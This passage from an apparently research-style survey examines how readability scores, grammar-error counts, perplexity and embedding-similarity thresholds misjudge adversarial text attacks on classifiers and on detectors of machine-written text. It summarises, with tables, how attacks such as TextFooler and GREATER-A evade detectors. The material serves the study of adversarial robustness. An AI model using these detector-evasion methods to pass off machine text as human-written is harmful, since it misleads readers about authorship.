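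Adding "not" makes S1 slightly easier than S0 according to Reading Ease but slightly harder according to the grade level. The extra word makes the sentence longer, but it has only one syllable, so it lowers the average number of syllables per word. This lower average outweighs the added length in Reading Ease but not in the grade level.

### Why no threshold can test meaning

Reading Ease cannot test whether an edit preserves meaning, because the score depends only on the numbers of words, sentences and syllables. "The drug is bad for children" scores 102.0, the same as S0, and so does the nonsense "Children for safe is drug the." A researcher who accepted only edits that left the score unchanged would therefore accept both. To accept the harmless paraphrase S2, the researcher would have to allow a change of 84 points, which is larger than the difference between a comic strip and a law review.

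The grade level has the same problem. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) notes that it uses neither the source sentence nor a reference text.

As with BERTScore, an edit changes the score less in a longer text. In a patient leaflet with 200 words, ten sentences and 300 syllables, inserting "not" into one sentence changes Reading Ease by about 0.1.

### How studies of machine-text detection use the index

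Studies of detectors of machine-written text often use Reading Ease. The attacks in these studies edit machine-written passages so that a detector classifies them as human-written, and researchers want to know how much the edits changed the text.

The appendix to *Iron Sharpens Iron* defines the change in Reading Ease, written Δ*r*, as the variation in readability, with smaller values meaning less change, but does not state whether the average keeps plus and minus signs. Across 15 attack settings the values run from 3.1 to 72.2. Some of them are:

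| Attack | Sentence-embedding similarity | Change in Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|
| GREATER-A | 0.951 | 9.2 |
| PWWS | 0.949 | 12.8 |
| TextFooler | 0.930 | 21.1 |
| A2T | 0.922 | 32.1 |
| GREATER-A, without querying the detector | 0.92 | 4.6 |
| FastTextDodger | 0.919 | 55.1 |
| Back Translation | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| HQA | 0.885 | 72.2 |
| Rewrite | 0.79 | 15.6 |

Similarity and readability change are different measurements. FastTextDodger and the version of GREATER-A that doesn't query the detector have almost the same similarity, but one changed Reading Ease twelve times as much as the other. The paper credits GREATER-A with the "best readability" among the attacks that query the detector, because it had the highest similarity and the smallest Δ*r*. Neither number supports that description, since similarity doesn't measure readability and a small Δ*r* means only that the text is about as readable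 as before. An original that was hard to read would stay hard to read.

Some of these changes are too large for word replacements to explain easily. A2T changed 7% of the tokens. If longer words caused the whole 32-point change, each replacement would have had to add more than five syllables, and few synonyms are that much longer. Edits that added or removed full stops are a more likely cause. A few extreme texts could also have raised the average, since the score has no minimum.

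*TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering six attacks, 13 detectors and six sets of texts, uses Reading Ease more carefully. It treats readability as "text complexity" and measures meaning separately, using sentence-embedding similarity and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In the researchers' view, a good attack should leave a text's complexity nearly unchanged. They report the direction and size of each change, and the average changes range from −14.4 to +24.9.

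| Attack and texts | Sentence-embedding similarity | Reading Ease before | Reading Ease after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Reuters news | 0.895 | 48.9 | 34.4 | −14.4 |
| Prompt, essays | 0.880 | 41.2 | 28.2 | −12.9 |
| Dipper, essays | 0.872 | 41.2 | 50.3 | +9.2 |
| HMGC, essays | 0.868 | 41.2 | 39.7 | −1.5 |
| Dipper, science and engineering | 0.729 | 30.1 | 32.2 | +2.2 |
| TOBLEND, science and engineering | 0.648 | 30.1 | 54.9 | +24.9 |
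| Recursion, Reuters news | 0.416 | 48.9 | 67.9 | +19.0 |

The three attacks on essays had nearly equal similarity scores, but one made the essays 9 points easier to read, one made them 13 points harder, and one barely changed their readability. In the science and engineering texts, Dipper changed the readability score by only 2 points, even though the similarity was just 0.729.

However, changes in readability are somewhat related to damage. TOBLEND and Recursion had the lowest similarities on nearly every set of texts, and they also raised Reading Ease by 7 to 25 points. An attack that rewrites heavily will often change sentence length and vocabulary along with the content. But the direction of the change is misleading here. Recursion made the Reuters articles considerably easier to read by this index, even though their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language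 model, rose more than fivefold.

### What a change in score can show

A change in Reading Ease shows that the average sentence length or the average word length changed. This can be useful evidence about register, or how formal or technical a text sounds. The Prompt attack moved the essays from a range usually described as college level to one described as suitable for graduates. A teacher who knows a student's writing might notice that, and so might a reader who compares two versions of the same article. The change is therefore relevant to the non-suspicion constraint, though the formula does not show how large it must be before readers notice.

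It also makes sense to compare the readability of groups of texts. In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) scored about 41,000 human-written news articles and 290,000 that language models wrote from the same headlines. The machine-written articles tended to be less readable. This is a difference in style between the groups, and measuring it does not require the articles to say the same things.

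A single score doesn't show which average changed. The 12.9-point drop for the essays could come from about 13 more words per sentence, 0.15 more syllables per word, or a mixture of the two. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting the two averages separately, along with other statistics such as the share of sentences a program has split.

They show the benefit with programs that simplify news articles. The original sentences averaged 23.1 words. One program, Hybrid, cut this to 12.4, close to the 12.7 of the human simplifications, and had the best grade level of the five programs they examined. But it never split a sentence, so it must have shortened sentences by deleting words. The grade level did not reflect this, although deleting half a sentence is very different for a reader from splitting it.

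### Improving the score by damaging the text

Tanprasert and Kauchak also tested how easily someone could improve a text's grade level without improving the text. They damaged the output of the same five programs in six ways, such as inserting a full stop at a random place in a sentence or replacing its longest word with "the". They varied the share of damaged sentences from 10% to 100% and averaged the results over 100 runs.

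They compared the grade level with BLEU and with SARI, which checks the words a program added, kept and deleted against human simplifications. Higher is better for both. These are the results for a program called Dress-Ls:

| Damage | Grade level | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in 10% of sentences | 4.54 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop in every sentence | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
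| Longest word replaced in every sentence | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Both, in every sentence | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Adding stray full stops to a tenth of the sentences was enough to move Dress-Ls ahead of Hybrid, which had a grade level of 4.78. Dress-Ls already had the best BLEU and SARI scores, so it would have led on all three metrics even though the added full stops made its text worse.

Replacing the longest word is more worrying for meaning preservation, because long words often carry much of the content. It turns S0 into "The drug is safe for the", so readers can no longer tell whom the drug is safe for, yet Reading Ease rises from 102.0 to 116.1.

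If researchers treat easier text as better, any attack that happens to break up sentences or drop long words will look good, even if it was not designed to improve the readability score.

### Agreement with human ratings

Evidence on how well these formulas match people's judgments of difficulty is mixed, and much of it comes from text simplification. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) justifies using the grade level by citing 2021 work by Scialom and colleagues, in which the grade level had the highest correlation with human judgments. But Tanprasert and Kauchak cite a 2018 comparison of 30 metrics by Martin and colleagues, in which average sentence length and average syllables per word agreed with human judgments better than the grade level, which combines them.

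The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the highest correlation in a comparison depends on which other metrics were included, and it may still be low. The second finding also supports reporting the averages separately. Neither finding is evidence about meaning, because readers and a formula could agree that S2 is harder to read than S0 whether or not the two sentences give the same advice.

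The formulas are incomplete even as measures of difficulty. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists fluency, redundancy and coherence among the factors that affect readability, and adds that readability also depends on the reader. It advises caution with the Flesch measures, citing Tanprasert and Kauchak. Their experiment is strong evidence that the grade level is easy to manipulate, but it involved no readers, so it does not measure how well the formula works on undamaged text.

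Researchers still use the grade level. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) reports it alongside BERTScore, BLEU and SARI. This is reasonable for simplification, which aims to make a text easier to read. An adversarial edit usually doesn't have that aim, so neither a higher nor a lower score is better in itself.

### Counting errors, short texts and averages

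Adversarial edits can also distort the formula's counts. Programs count syllables by using a pronunciation dictionary, which doesn't contain misspelled words, or by applying spelling rules. Suppose a program counts each group of neighbouring vowels as one syllable. "Medication" has four groups, but the typo "medciation" has three, because the "i" and "a" are now adjacent. In S2 this typo raises Reading Ease by 12 points, though it doesn't make the sentence easier to read. A stray space has a similar effect. If "children" becomes "chil dren" in S0, the program counts seven one-syllable words, and the score rises from 102.0 to 115.1.

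Sentence counts are just as unreliable. A simple program may treat the full stop in "Dr." or the decimal point in "3.5" as the end of a sentence. Missing the real ends of sentences can be much worse. If an edit removes every full stop from the 200-word leaflet, the program counts one sentence of 200 words instead of ten sentences of 20, and the score falls by 183 points, even though people could still read most of the leaflet.

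Software can add errors of its own, and the figures from Tanprasert and Kauchak seem to contain one. When they inserted "the" into a growing share of the Dress-Ls sentences, the grade level fell by about 0.02 with each extra 10%, but it jumped by 0.37 between 60% and 70%. The sentences originally averaged 14.39 words, so their average length passed 15 in that same interval. Other programs' scores also jump where their average sentence length passes a whole number, which suggests that the software rounded the average down to a whole number.

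The software may also have counted each inserted full stop as a word with no syllables. By the formula, inserting a full stop in every sentence should lower the grade level by about 2.8, but the published drop is 3.6. The published conclusion holds either way, but small differences in readability between two studies may come from the software.

Readability scores are unstable for short texts. Flesch's procedure used samples of 100 words, in which one extra syllable lowers Reading Ease by 0.8. In a six-word sentence, it lowers the score by 14.1. A change of 14 points could mean a thorough change of style in an essay or one extra syllable in a tweet. A study that mixes short and long texts should not average their scores.

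Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If an attack makes half the texts 15 points easier and the other half 15 points harder, the average change is zero. RAFT, another attack in *TH-Bench*, shows this on a small scale. Its published average changes on the six sets of texts were −0.4, +2.1, −0.4, +1.9, +4.8 and −6.1. These average 0.3, but their absolute values average 2.6. Each of the six figures is itself a signed average, so the typical change to a single text may be larger still. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the absolute changes to individual texts, and by publishing the signed average as well to show whether the texts became easier or harder overall.

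## What grammar-error counts measure

The third common proxy, the grammar-error count, usually comes from LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It can change after edits that a readability formula does not detect, such as replacing "is" with "are" in S3.

### How the checker finds errors

LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and words, tags each word with its possible parts of speech, and searches for patterns. According to LanguageTool's *Development Overview*, its rules describe errors rather than correct sentences. One sample rule searches for "bed" or "bat" followed by "English" or "attitude" and suggests "bad", so it catches "Sorry for my bed English". Errors that no rule describes usually go uncounted.

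Other rules use the tags, including one that flags "has" or "have" before the wrong form of a verb, as in "They have went home". It skips any word that could also be a past participle, an adjective, an adverb or an uncountable noun. Otherwise it would flag "They have cash", since "cash" can be a verb. This exception probably also makes the rule miss real errors such as "They have research the drug".

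S3 has a similar problem. A rule against "drug are" would catch "The drug are safe for children", but it would also flag the correct sentence "The side effects of the drug are mild". Limiting the rule to the start of a sentence would prevent this false alarm but miss the same error elsewhere.

LanguageTool has thousands of hand-written rules for English, according to Morris and colleagues. It also uses statistics to find unusual word sequences and a language model to find commonly confused words.

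### What researchers count

Researchers compute several measures from the checker's output. The last column gives each measure's value for S1, S2 and S3 combined, which have 20 words.

| Measure | Definition | S1–S3 together |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | All errors in the attacked texts | 1 |
| Introduced errors | Errors in the attacked texts but not in the originals | 1 |
| Errors per word | Errors present divided by the number of words | 0.05 |
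| Share of texts with new errors | Attacked texts with at least one introduced error | 1 in 3 |

These values come from reading the sentences, not from running the program. S1 and S2 add no error, and S3 adds one. A researcher who rejects every edit that adds an error would therefore accept S1, which reverses the safety advice, and reject S3, which any reader would understand. The researcher would also correctly accept S2, but only because it is grammatical.

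Papers also report the increase in errors as a rate. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, define a "grammar error rate" as the rate of increased errors in successful attacks compared with the originals, but don't say what they divide by. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses an "error increase rate". If such a rate divides by the original's error count, one new error is a 100% increase for a text that had one error and a 10% increase for a text that had ten. The rate is undefined for a text that had none.

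Researchers often take the difference between the total error counts of the original and attacked texts instead of matching individual errors. If an edit corrects one mistake and introduces another, the difference is zero despite the new error.

### The errors that word substitution makes

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on the output of two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. These percentages are not directly comparable because the attacks targeted different classifiers and used partly different datasets.

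Text length probably affects these shares too. TextFooler added errors to 61% of Yelp reviews and 53% of IMDB reviews, but to only 28% of the single-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A longer text usually needs more replacements, and each one can introduce an error.

The total number of errors rose by 39%, but some types became more than ten times as common. Morris and colleagues give these counts for 3,115 texts before and after the attacks:

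| Error | Example from an attacked text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
| Missing "are" or "were" | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates, lanky flick" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after "can't" or "did" | "i can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun straight after a pronoun | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after "can" | "we can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
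| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

Errors of these seven types rose from 67 to 1,054 in total. People rarely write "want to knew", even in careless reviews, but the attack produces it by replacing one word without changing the words around it. It also changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", where "grates" is related to "grating" but is the wrong part of speech.

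The similarity scores that attacks use to choose synonyms can encourage such errors. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used the same kind of word embeddings as TextFooler to compare words with possible replacements. A word's other forms, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tended to have higher cosine similarity to it than its synonyms did. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours wrong forms over synonyms. Sentence-embedding similarity had the same bias, since edits that only changed the forms of words scored highest.

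Many of these edits are ungrammatical but keep the meaning. "They does", for example, is as clear as "they do". Other replacements change the meaning without breaking the grammar. In one review from the experiments by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The edit introduces no obvious grammatical error but turns a criticism into faint praise.

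### Errors the checker misses

A low count can also mean that the checker missed errors. Chiang and Lee suspected this after reading the output of a stricter attack, which used LanguageTool to reject ungrammatical edits but still produced many wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool reported no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per text. If each reported error corresponds to one changed verb, it missed about 78% of the changed verbs.

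The test was severe because several wrong verbs in one text may confuse the tagging that the rules depend on. LanguageTool might do better with one wrong verb at a time. Still, the result shows that zero reported errors is weak evidence that an attacked text is grammatical, especially when the attack tends to change verb forms.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues also suggests that the checker misses many errors. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the attacked texts, while people reported introduced errors in 40.6% of the pairs they compared. LanguageTool's figure covers all errors, including any already in the original text, so counting only introduced errors could lower it or leave it unchanged but could not close the gap.

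Some of the gap may come from the readers. TextFooler turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which is grammatical but makes no sense. A reader asked whether the edit "introduced grammar errors" might well answer yes, because the phrase is plainly wrong and they have no better way to report it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that as attacks changed more of the words, LanguageTool found more errors but people reported fewer. They take this as further evidence that rule-based checkers don't measure grammar as people perceive it. The finding is doubtful because it relies on the question about texts shown alone, and the analysis may have counted the answers to that question backwards. If so, people also found heavily edited texts less grammatical, which matches LanguageTool's results.

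Dyrmishi and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the results for present and introduced errors, because participants judged different texts in the two settings. For introduced errors, where the wording was clear, they found no significant link with the share of words changed.

### False alarms and settings

The checker also reports errors in unedited texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues found an average of 10.8 errors in unedited IMDB reviews, even after excluding capitalisation errors because all the reviews were in lower case. Some of the remaining errors were probably real, since people write reviews informally. Others may have come from preprocessing, which had turned "I've" into "i ve".

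Tokenised datasets cause similar trouble because they put spaces around punctuation, as in "boring , strange", and a proofreading program may treat each space as a mistake. Morris and colleagues note that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which are tokenised and in lower case. This could lead it to flag correct text or miss real errors.

LanguageTool also reports errors in unedited news texts. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 error-free texts from a test set of about 7,600 items. If they screened the whole set to find them, LanguageTool reported at least one error in 86% of the unedited items.

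Comparing each attacked text with its original cancels the false alarms that appear in both, but raw counts from different studies remain hard to compare. IMDB reviews average about 215 words, so the figure from Mozes and colleagues is roughly one error every 20 words. At that rate, a 36-word text would contain nearly two errors before any attack. Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used texts of up to 50 words, report errors in only 17.7% of attacked texts. The two teams probably prepared their texts differently or used different settings.

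A grammar-error count depends on whether the checker also counts spelling errors. A reply in *Grammar Checker Customization*, a thread on LanguageTool's forum, advises users who want only grammar checking to turn off the spelling and style rules. With the spelling rules on, "fo01ish" counts as an error even though readers can still recognize "foolish". Unfamiliar names and slang may count too.

The error count also depends on the version of the grammar checker. LanguageTool 2.8, released in 2014, added English rules, corrected its tagging dictionary and fixed false alarms in other languages, according to its change log. Researchers should therefore report the version and rule categories they used, and check the original and edited texts with the same setup.

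### Attacks with more errors can preserve more meaning

In the results from Mozes and colleagues, attacks that introduced more grammar errors did not consistently do worse with readers, as they should if such errors were a good sign of lost meaning. The grammar figures cover all edited reviews, but the sentiment figures cover only those that fooled the classifier.

| Source of the edits | Reviews with more errors than the original (%) | Successful attacks that kept the sentiment (%) |
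|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 22.4 | 82 |
| People | 34.7 | 58 |
| Genetic search | 37.1 | 86 |
| TextFooler | 56.5 | 93 |
| BAE | 92.4 | 82 |

SememePSO and BAE kept the sentiment equally often, although BAE added errors to four times as many reviews. TextFooler had the second-worst grammar but kept the sentiment most often. BAE's high count may come partly from spelling errors, since in one review it replaced "dullest" with the word fragment "liest".

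Ni and colleagues tested three of the same methods on IMDB reviews and got the opposite order for grammar. Against their BERT-based classifier, BAE had the lowest grammar error rate, at 0.19, followed by the genetic search at 0.21 and PSO at 0.22. The studies used different classifiers and possibly different versions of BAE, and Ni and colleagues excluded heavily edited texts. So even the ranking of attacks by grammar depends on how a study is set up.

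Even a grammar checker that agreed perfectly with the readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues would have favoured the wrong attacks for preserving meaning. CLARE had the lowest share of pairs with introduced errors but tied for last on meaning, while TextFooler had the second-highest share, at 50.5%, and came third on meaning. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the share with introduced errors and the average meaning score is about 0.5, but it would need to be negative for error counts to work as a quality check. Nine attacks are too few to establish that attacks that introduce more errors generally preserve meaning better.

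The likely reason is that CLARE picks words that fit the gap, whatever they mean, while TextFooler picks words whose embeddings are close to the original word's. TextFooler's substitutes therefore stay closer to the original meaning but often have the wrong grammatical form.

### Fluent rewrites

Grammar-error counts are useful against word substitution because replacing single words can introduce errors such as "they does". A language model that rewrites a whole passage avoids most of these errors because it can change a verb and its subject together. Its rewrite can have an error count of zero whether it is faithful or misleading.

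The error count can even fall after an attack that changes the meaning. Suppose a model rewrites "The phone dont charge and the screen are dim" as "The phone charges slowly, and its screen is dim." The rewrite removes two grammatical errors but changes a phone that doesn't charge into one that charges slowly.

In the 2026 experiment by Ha and colleagues, described earlier, the models' false medical conclusions were coherent. The researchers did not count grammar errors, but a grammar checker finds few errors in coherent prose, so error counts would probably not have distinguished these conclusions from the sound ones.

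Error counts from word-level attacks are a poor basis for setting an error limit on rewrites. Counting errors may still catch an occasional garbled rewrite, but it can't show which grammatically clean rewrites keep the original meaning.

### Perplexity and acceptability

Papers often report perplexity beside the grammar count, as a measure of fluency. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

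perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)).

Lower perplexity means that a language model finds the text more predictable. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* calculates perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model.

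Perplexity can detect an odd word that breaks no grammar rule, such as "motorbike" in the film review. As with BERTScore, a single edit affects it less in a longer text. Suppose one replacement has a probability of 1/5,000 and every other token stays at 1/50. Perplexity rises from 50 to 63 in a 20-token text, but only to 51 in a 200-token text.

Grammar error rate and perplexity can rank attacks differently. Among the nine methods that Ni and colleagues ran on IMDB reviews against the BERT-based classifier, CLARE tied for the lowest grammar error rate, at 0.18, but had the highest perplexity, at 101. A2T had a higher error rate, at 0.22, but the second-lowest perplexity, at 62. Perplexity also varies with the kind of text. Ni and colleagues' own method had a perplexity of 60 on IMDB and 229 on a set of short emotional messages. Their table does not give the perplexity of the original texts,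 so readers cannot tell how much of either figure is due to the attack.

An acceptability classifier is a model trained to predict whether a speaker of the language would accept a sentence. Morris and colleagues cite 2018 work by Warstadt and colleagues, who trained sentence encoders to tell real sentences from fake ones as a proxy for this judgment. Such a classifier does not need a written rule for every error, so it could label "want to knew" unacceptable without a rule about "to". But it may not identify the error, and its output depends on its training sentences. It should label both S0 and S1 acceptable, since both are normal English.

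Neither grammar-error counts nor perplexity compares the attacked text with the original, so neither can test whether the edit kept the meaning. One attacked text in the study by Ni and colleagues changes "not feeling particularly sociable" to "not feeling particularly lonely". Both phrases are fluent, but they describe different states of mind. A false statement can even have lower perplexity than a true one. "The drug is safe for children" is probably more predictable than "The drug is safe for ferrets", whichever is true.

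An ablation by Ni and colleagues, which changed one part of their attack at a time, shows a trade-off between fluency and similarity. When replacement words came only from a masked language model, perplexity was 178 and the grammar error rate was 0.17. When they came from neighbours in an embedding space, both figures were slightly worse, at 201 and 0.19, but sentence-embedding similarity to the originals was higher, at 0.77 against 0.70. That similarity score is an imperfect proxy for meaning, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

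### When a grammar count is useful

A grammar-error count is most useful for judging whether a person or program would notice or correct an edit. Many writing tools and some text-processing systems correct mistakes automatically, and if a system turns "fo01ish" back into "foolish" before the classifier processes it, the attack fails. Ni et al. and Dyrmishi et al. both point out that spelling checkers can undo character edits. A researcher can test this directly by running the attacked texts through the corrector and then the classifier. This test is more informative than the count alone, because a checker may flag a mistake but suggest the wrong correction.

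The types of error can also help identify an attack. "Want to knew", "we can appreciative" and "a grates" in the same review suggest that a program has replaced words, whereas a single mistake is no reason for suspicion. The total number of errors is less useful, because it rose far less than these rare types did in the texts that Morris and colleagues checked.

Whether a human reader would notice a grammar error depends on the setting. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that grammar may matter in professional writing, where mistakes are rare. A wrong verb might make a customer suspicious of a bank's letter but go unnoticed in a restaurant review.

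Some experiments deliberately test how models handle grammatical errors. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports grammar and perplexity for most of its attacks, but not for one that deliberately changes the forms of words. That attack tests whether models trained on standard English discriminate against people who use other varieties, so filtering out its ungrammatical texts would remove the inputs the researchers wanted to test.

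## How thresholds and search decide what counts as a successful attack

Researchers use proxy metrics at two points in an experiment. During the search for an attack, the program discards any candidate edit that scores below a threshold on the metric. After the search, researchers score the finished attacked texts and publish the average as evidence of quality. For example, *LBA* reports average sentence-embedding similarity, and *Breaking the Reviewer* reports average BERTScore.

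Chiang and Lee describe the usual search procedure for word-substitution attacks. The program lists possible replacements for each word, decides which words to try first, and replaces them one at a time. After each replacement, it checks the constraints and runs the target model on the new text. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer and the text meets every constraint. TextFooler changed about nine words in news items that averaged 39 words.

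### One embedding for the whole text

Most of these filters use sentence-embedding similarity, often from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). USE turns a text of any length into a single list of 512 numbers, so the filter computes only one cosine similarity per pair, whereas BERTScore compares the texts token by token.

USE has much the same weakness with opposites as BERTScore. A single embedding could in principle handle negation better, because adding "not" could change the whole list of numbers instead of adding one poor match to an average. But *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports that USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity score of 0.90. The paper attributes this to USE's training, which partly consists of predicting sentences from their context and so gives opposites similar embeddings,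 as happens with individual words.

Chiang and Lee found the same problem in news items. They replaced between one and ten words per item and measured the drop in USE similarity. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did, and random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher. The scores for good and bad replacements overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) compared USE and BERTScore as filters, using one attack that swaps in synonyms to fool a classifier and another that swaps in at least three antonyms while keeping the similarity score high. A good filter should allow many of the synonym attacks before it allows many of the antonym ones. Morris measured this with a score from 0 to 1, and USE beat BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing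 entailment, USE scored 0.730 and BERTScore 0.590 with a BERT classifier. Morris calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint, but USE was hardly better on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, where it scored 0.383 to BERTScore's 0.382.

### How much depends on the filter

BERT-Attack and BAE choose replacement words in similar ways, but BAE's sentence-similarity threshold is much stricter. When Hauser and colleagues ran both on a news-topic classifier, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79% of texts and BAE on 14%.

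TextFooler requires a USE similarity of at least 0.878, but it compares each new version with the previous version rather than the original, so small changes can add up. A cosine similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 28.6 degrees between two embeddings. In the worst case, three steps in the same direction would turn the embedding by 86 degrees, leaving a similarity of 0.07 to the original even though each step passed the filter.

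Hauser and colleagues corrected this and then tried several stricter thresholds. The Yelp reviews in their test had fewer than 80 words.

| Version of TextFooler | Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Success, news (%) | Success, Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence filter | 0.5 | – | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| As published, compared with previous version | 0.5 | 0.878 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Compared with original | 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
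| Compared with original | 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5 | 42.6 |
| Compared with original | 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| Compared with original | 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

The published filter barely affected the attack success rate. Comparing the edited text with the original instead lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points on news and 41 on Yelp, with the same thresholds and classifier.

### Setting thresholds by human judgment

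Morris and colleagues based their thresholds on human ratings. They showed crowdworkers an original and an attacked text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Answers ran from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Ten people rated each text, and each combination of method and dataset included 100 successful attacks. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well short of the researchers' standard of 4 ("Agree").

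They then looked for thresholds that would meet this standard. After people judged pairs of words with different embedding similarities, the researchers set the minimum similarity for each replacement at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. Using this minimum, they generated attacks at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ratings for 100 texts at each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The researchers also added a grammar checker and named the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

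| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, TFAdjusted (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 87.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 76.0 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 | 87.3 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 | 80.3 |

The meaning ratings rose to about 4, or just below 4 on Yelp, and the success rate fell by at least 71 points on every dataset. The researchers conclude that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks once the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar.

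They also removed one constraint at a time to see how much each contributed. These are the resulting success rates. The MNLI figure with all constraints differs slightly from the one above, and the paper gives no explanation.

| Constraints in force | Yelp (%) | IMDB (%) | Rotten Tomatoes (%) | MNLI (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| Without sentence threshold | 22.9 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 44.4 | 31.2 |
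| Without word threshold | 74.6 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 82.7 | 69.8 |
| Without grammar checker | 5.8 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 9.0 |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. IMDB reviews are long, so a few bad replacements may have had little effect on the embedding of the whole text. The sentence threshold blocked more attacks on the much shorter Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Even a high sentence threshold can therefore allow bad replacements if nothing limits the individual words.

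The same study shows that a looser filter can easily make an attack look better. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack, but the two methods differed in both search and constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on Rotten Tomatoes reviews under the same two sets of constraints. GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often under both, at 95.0% against 91.1% with TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for changing the search.

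Morris and colleagues set the 0.98 threshold using a BERT encoder fine-tuned for sentence similarity, so there is no particular reason to apply it to USE or BERTScore. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks image-segmentation systems by paraphrasing their instructions, notes that many recent studies filter paraphrases by cosine similarity and that the cutoff depends on the embedding model.

### What a strict filter discards

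A filter can lower the success rate by rejecting good edits along with bad ones, and the rate then understates how often the model fails on texts that keep their meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject lower-scoring replacements that their raters had accepted.

Herel and colleagues, whose results support this objection, think the encoder is a bigger problem than the threshold. They built a new encoder, the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE), which averages the sentence embeddings from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including film and restaurant reviews, emotions, entailment and questions about programming. A classifier trained to separate praise from criticism has to give "good" and "bad" different embeddings. SPE scores the "good" and "bad" film sentences at 0.63, well below their threshold of 0.95.

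One study ran TextFooler with USE, BERTScore or SPE as the filter, and had five people rate 100 successful attacks from each run on a scale from 1 to 4. An attack counted as valid if its average rating was at least 2.5. The study then multiplied the attack success rate by the share of valid attacks to get the "real attack success rate".

| Texts | USE: reported (%) | USE: real (%) | BERTScore: reported (%) | BERTScore: real (%) | SPE: reported (%) | SPE: real (%) |
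|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 | 20.4 | 64.2 | 18.6 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1 | 27.0 | 65.8 | 37.5 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4 | 41.5 | 92.7 | 38.9 | 89.0 | 61.4 |
| Yelp | 90.5 | 7.2 | 89.8 | 7.2 | 87.4 | 36.7 |

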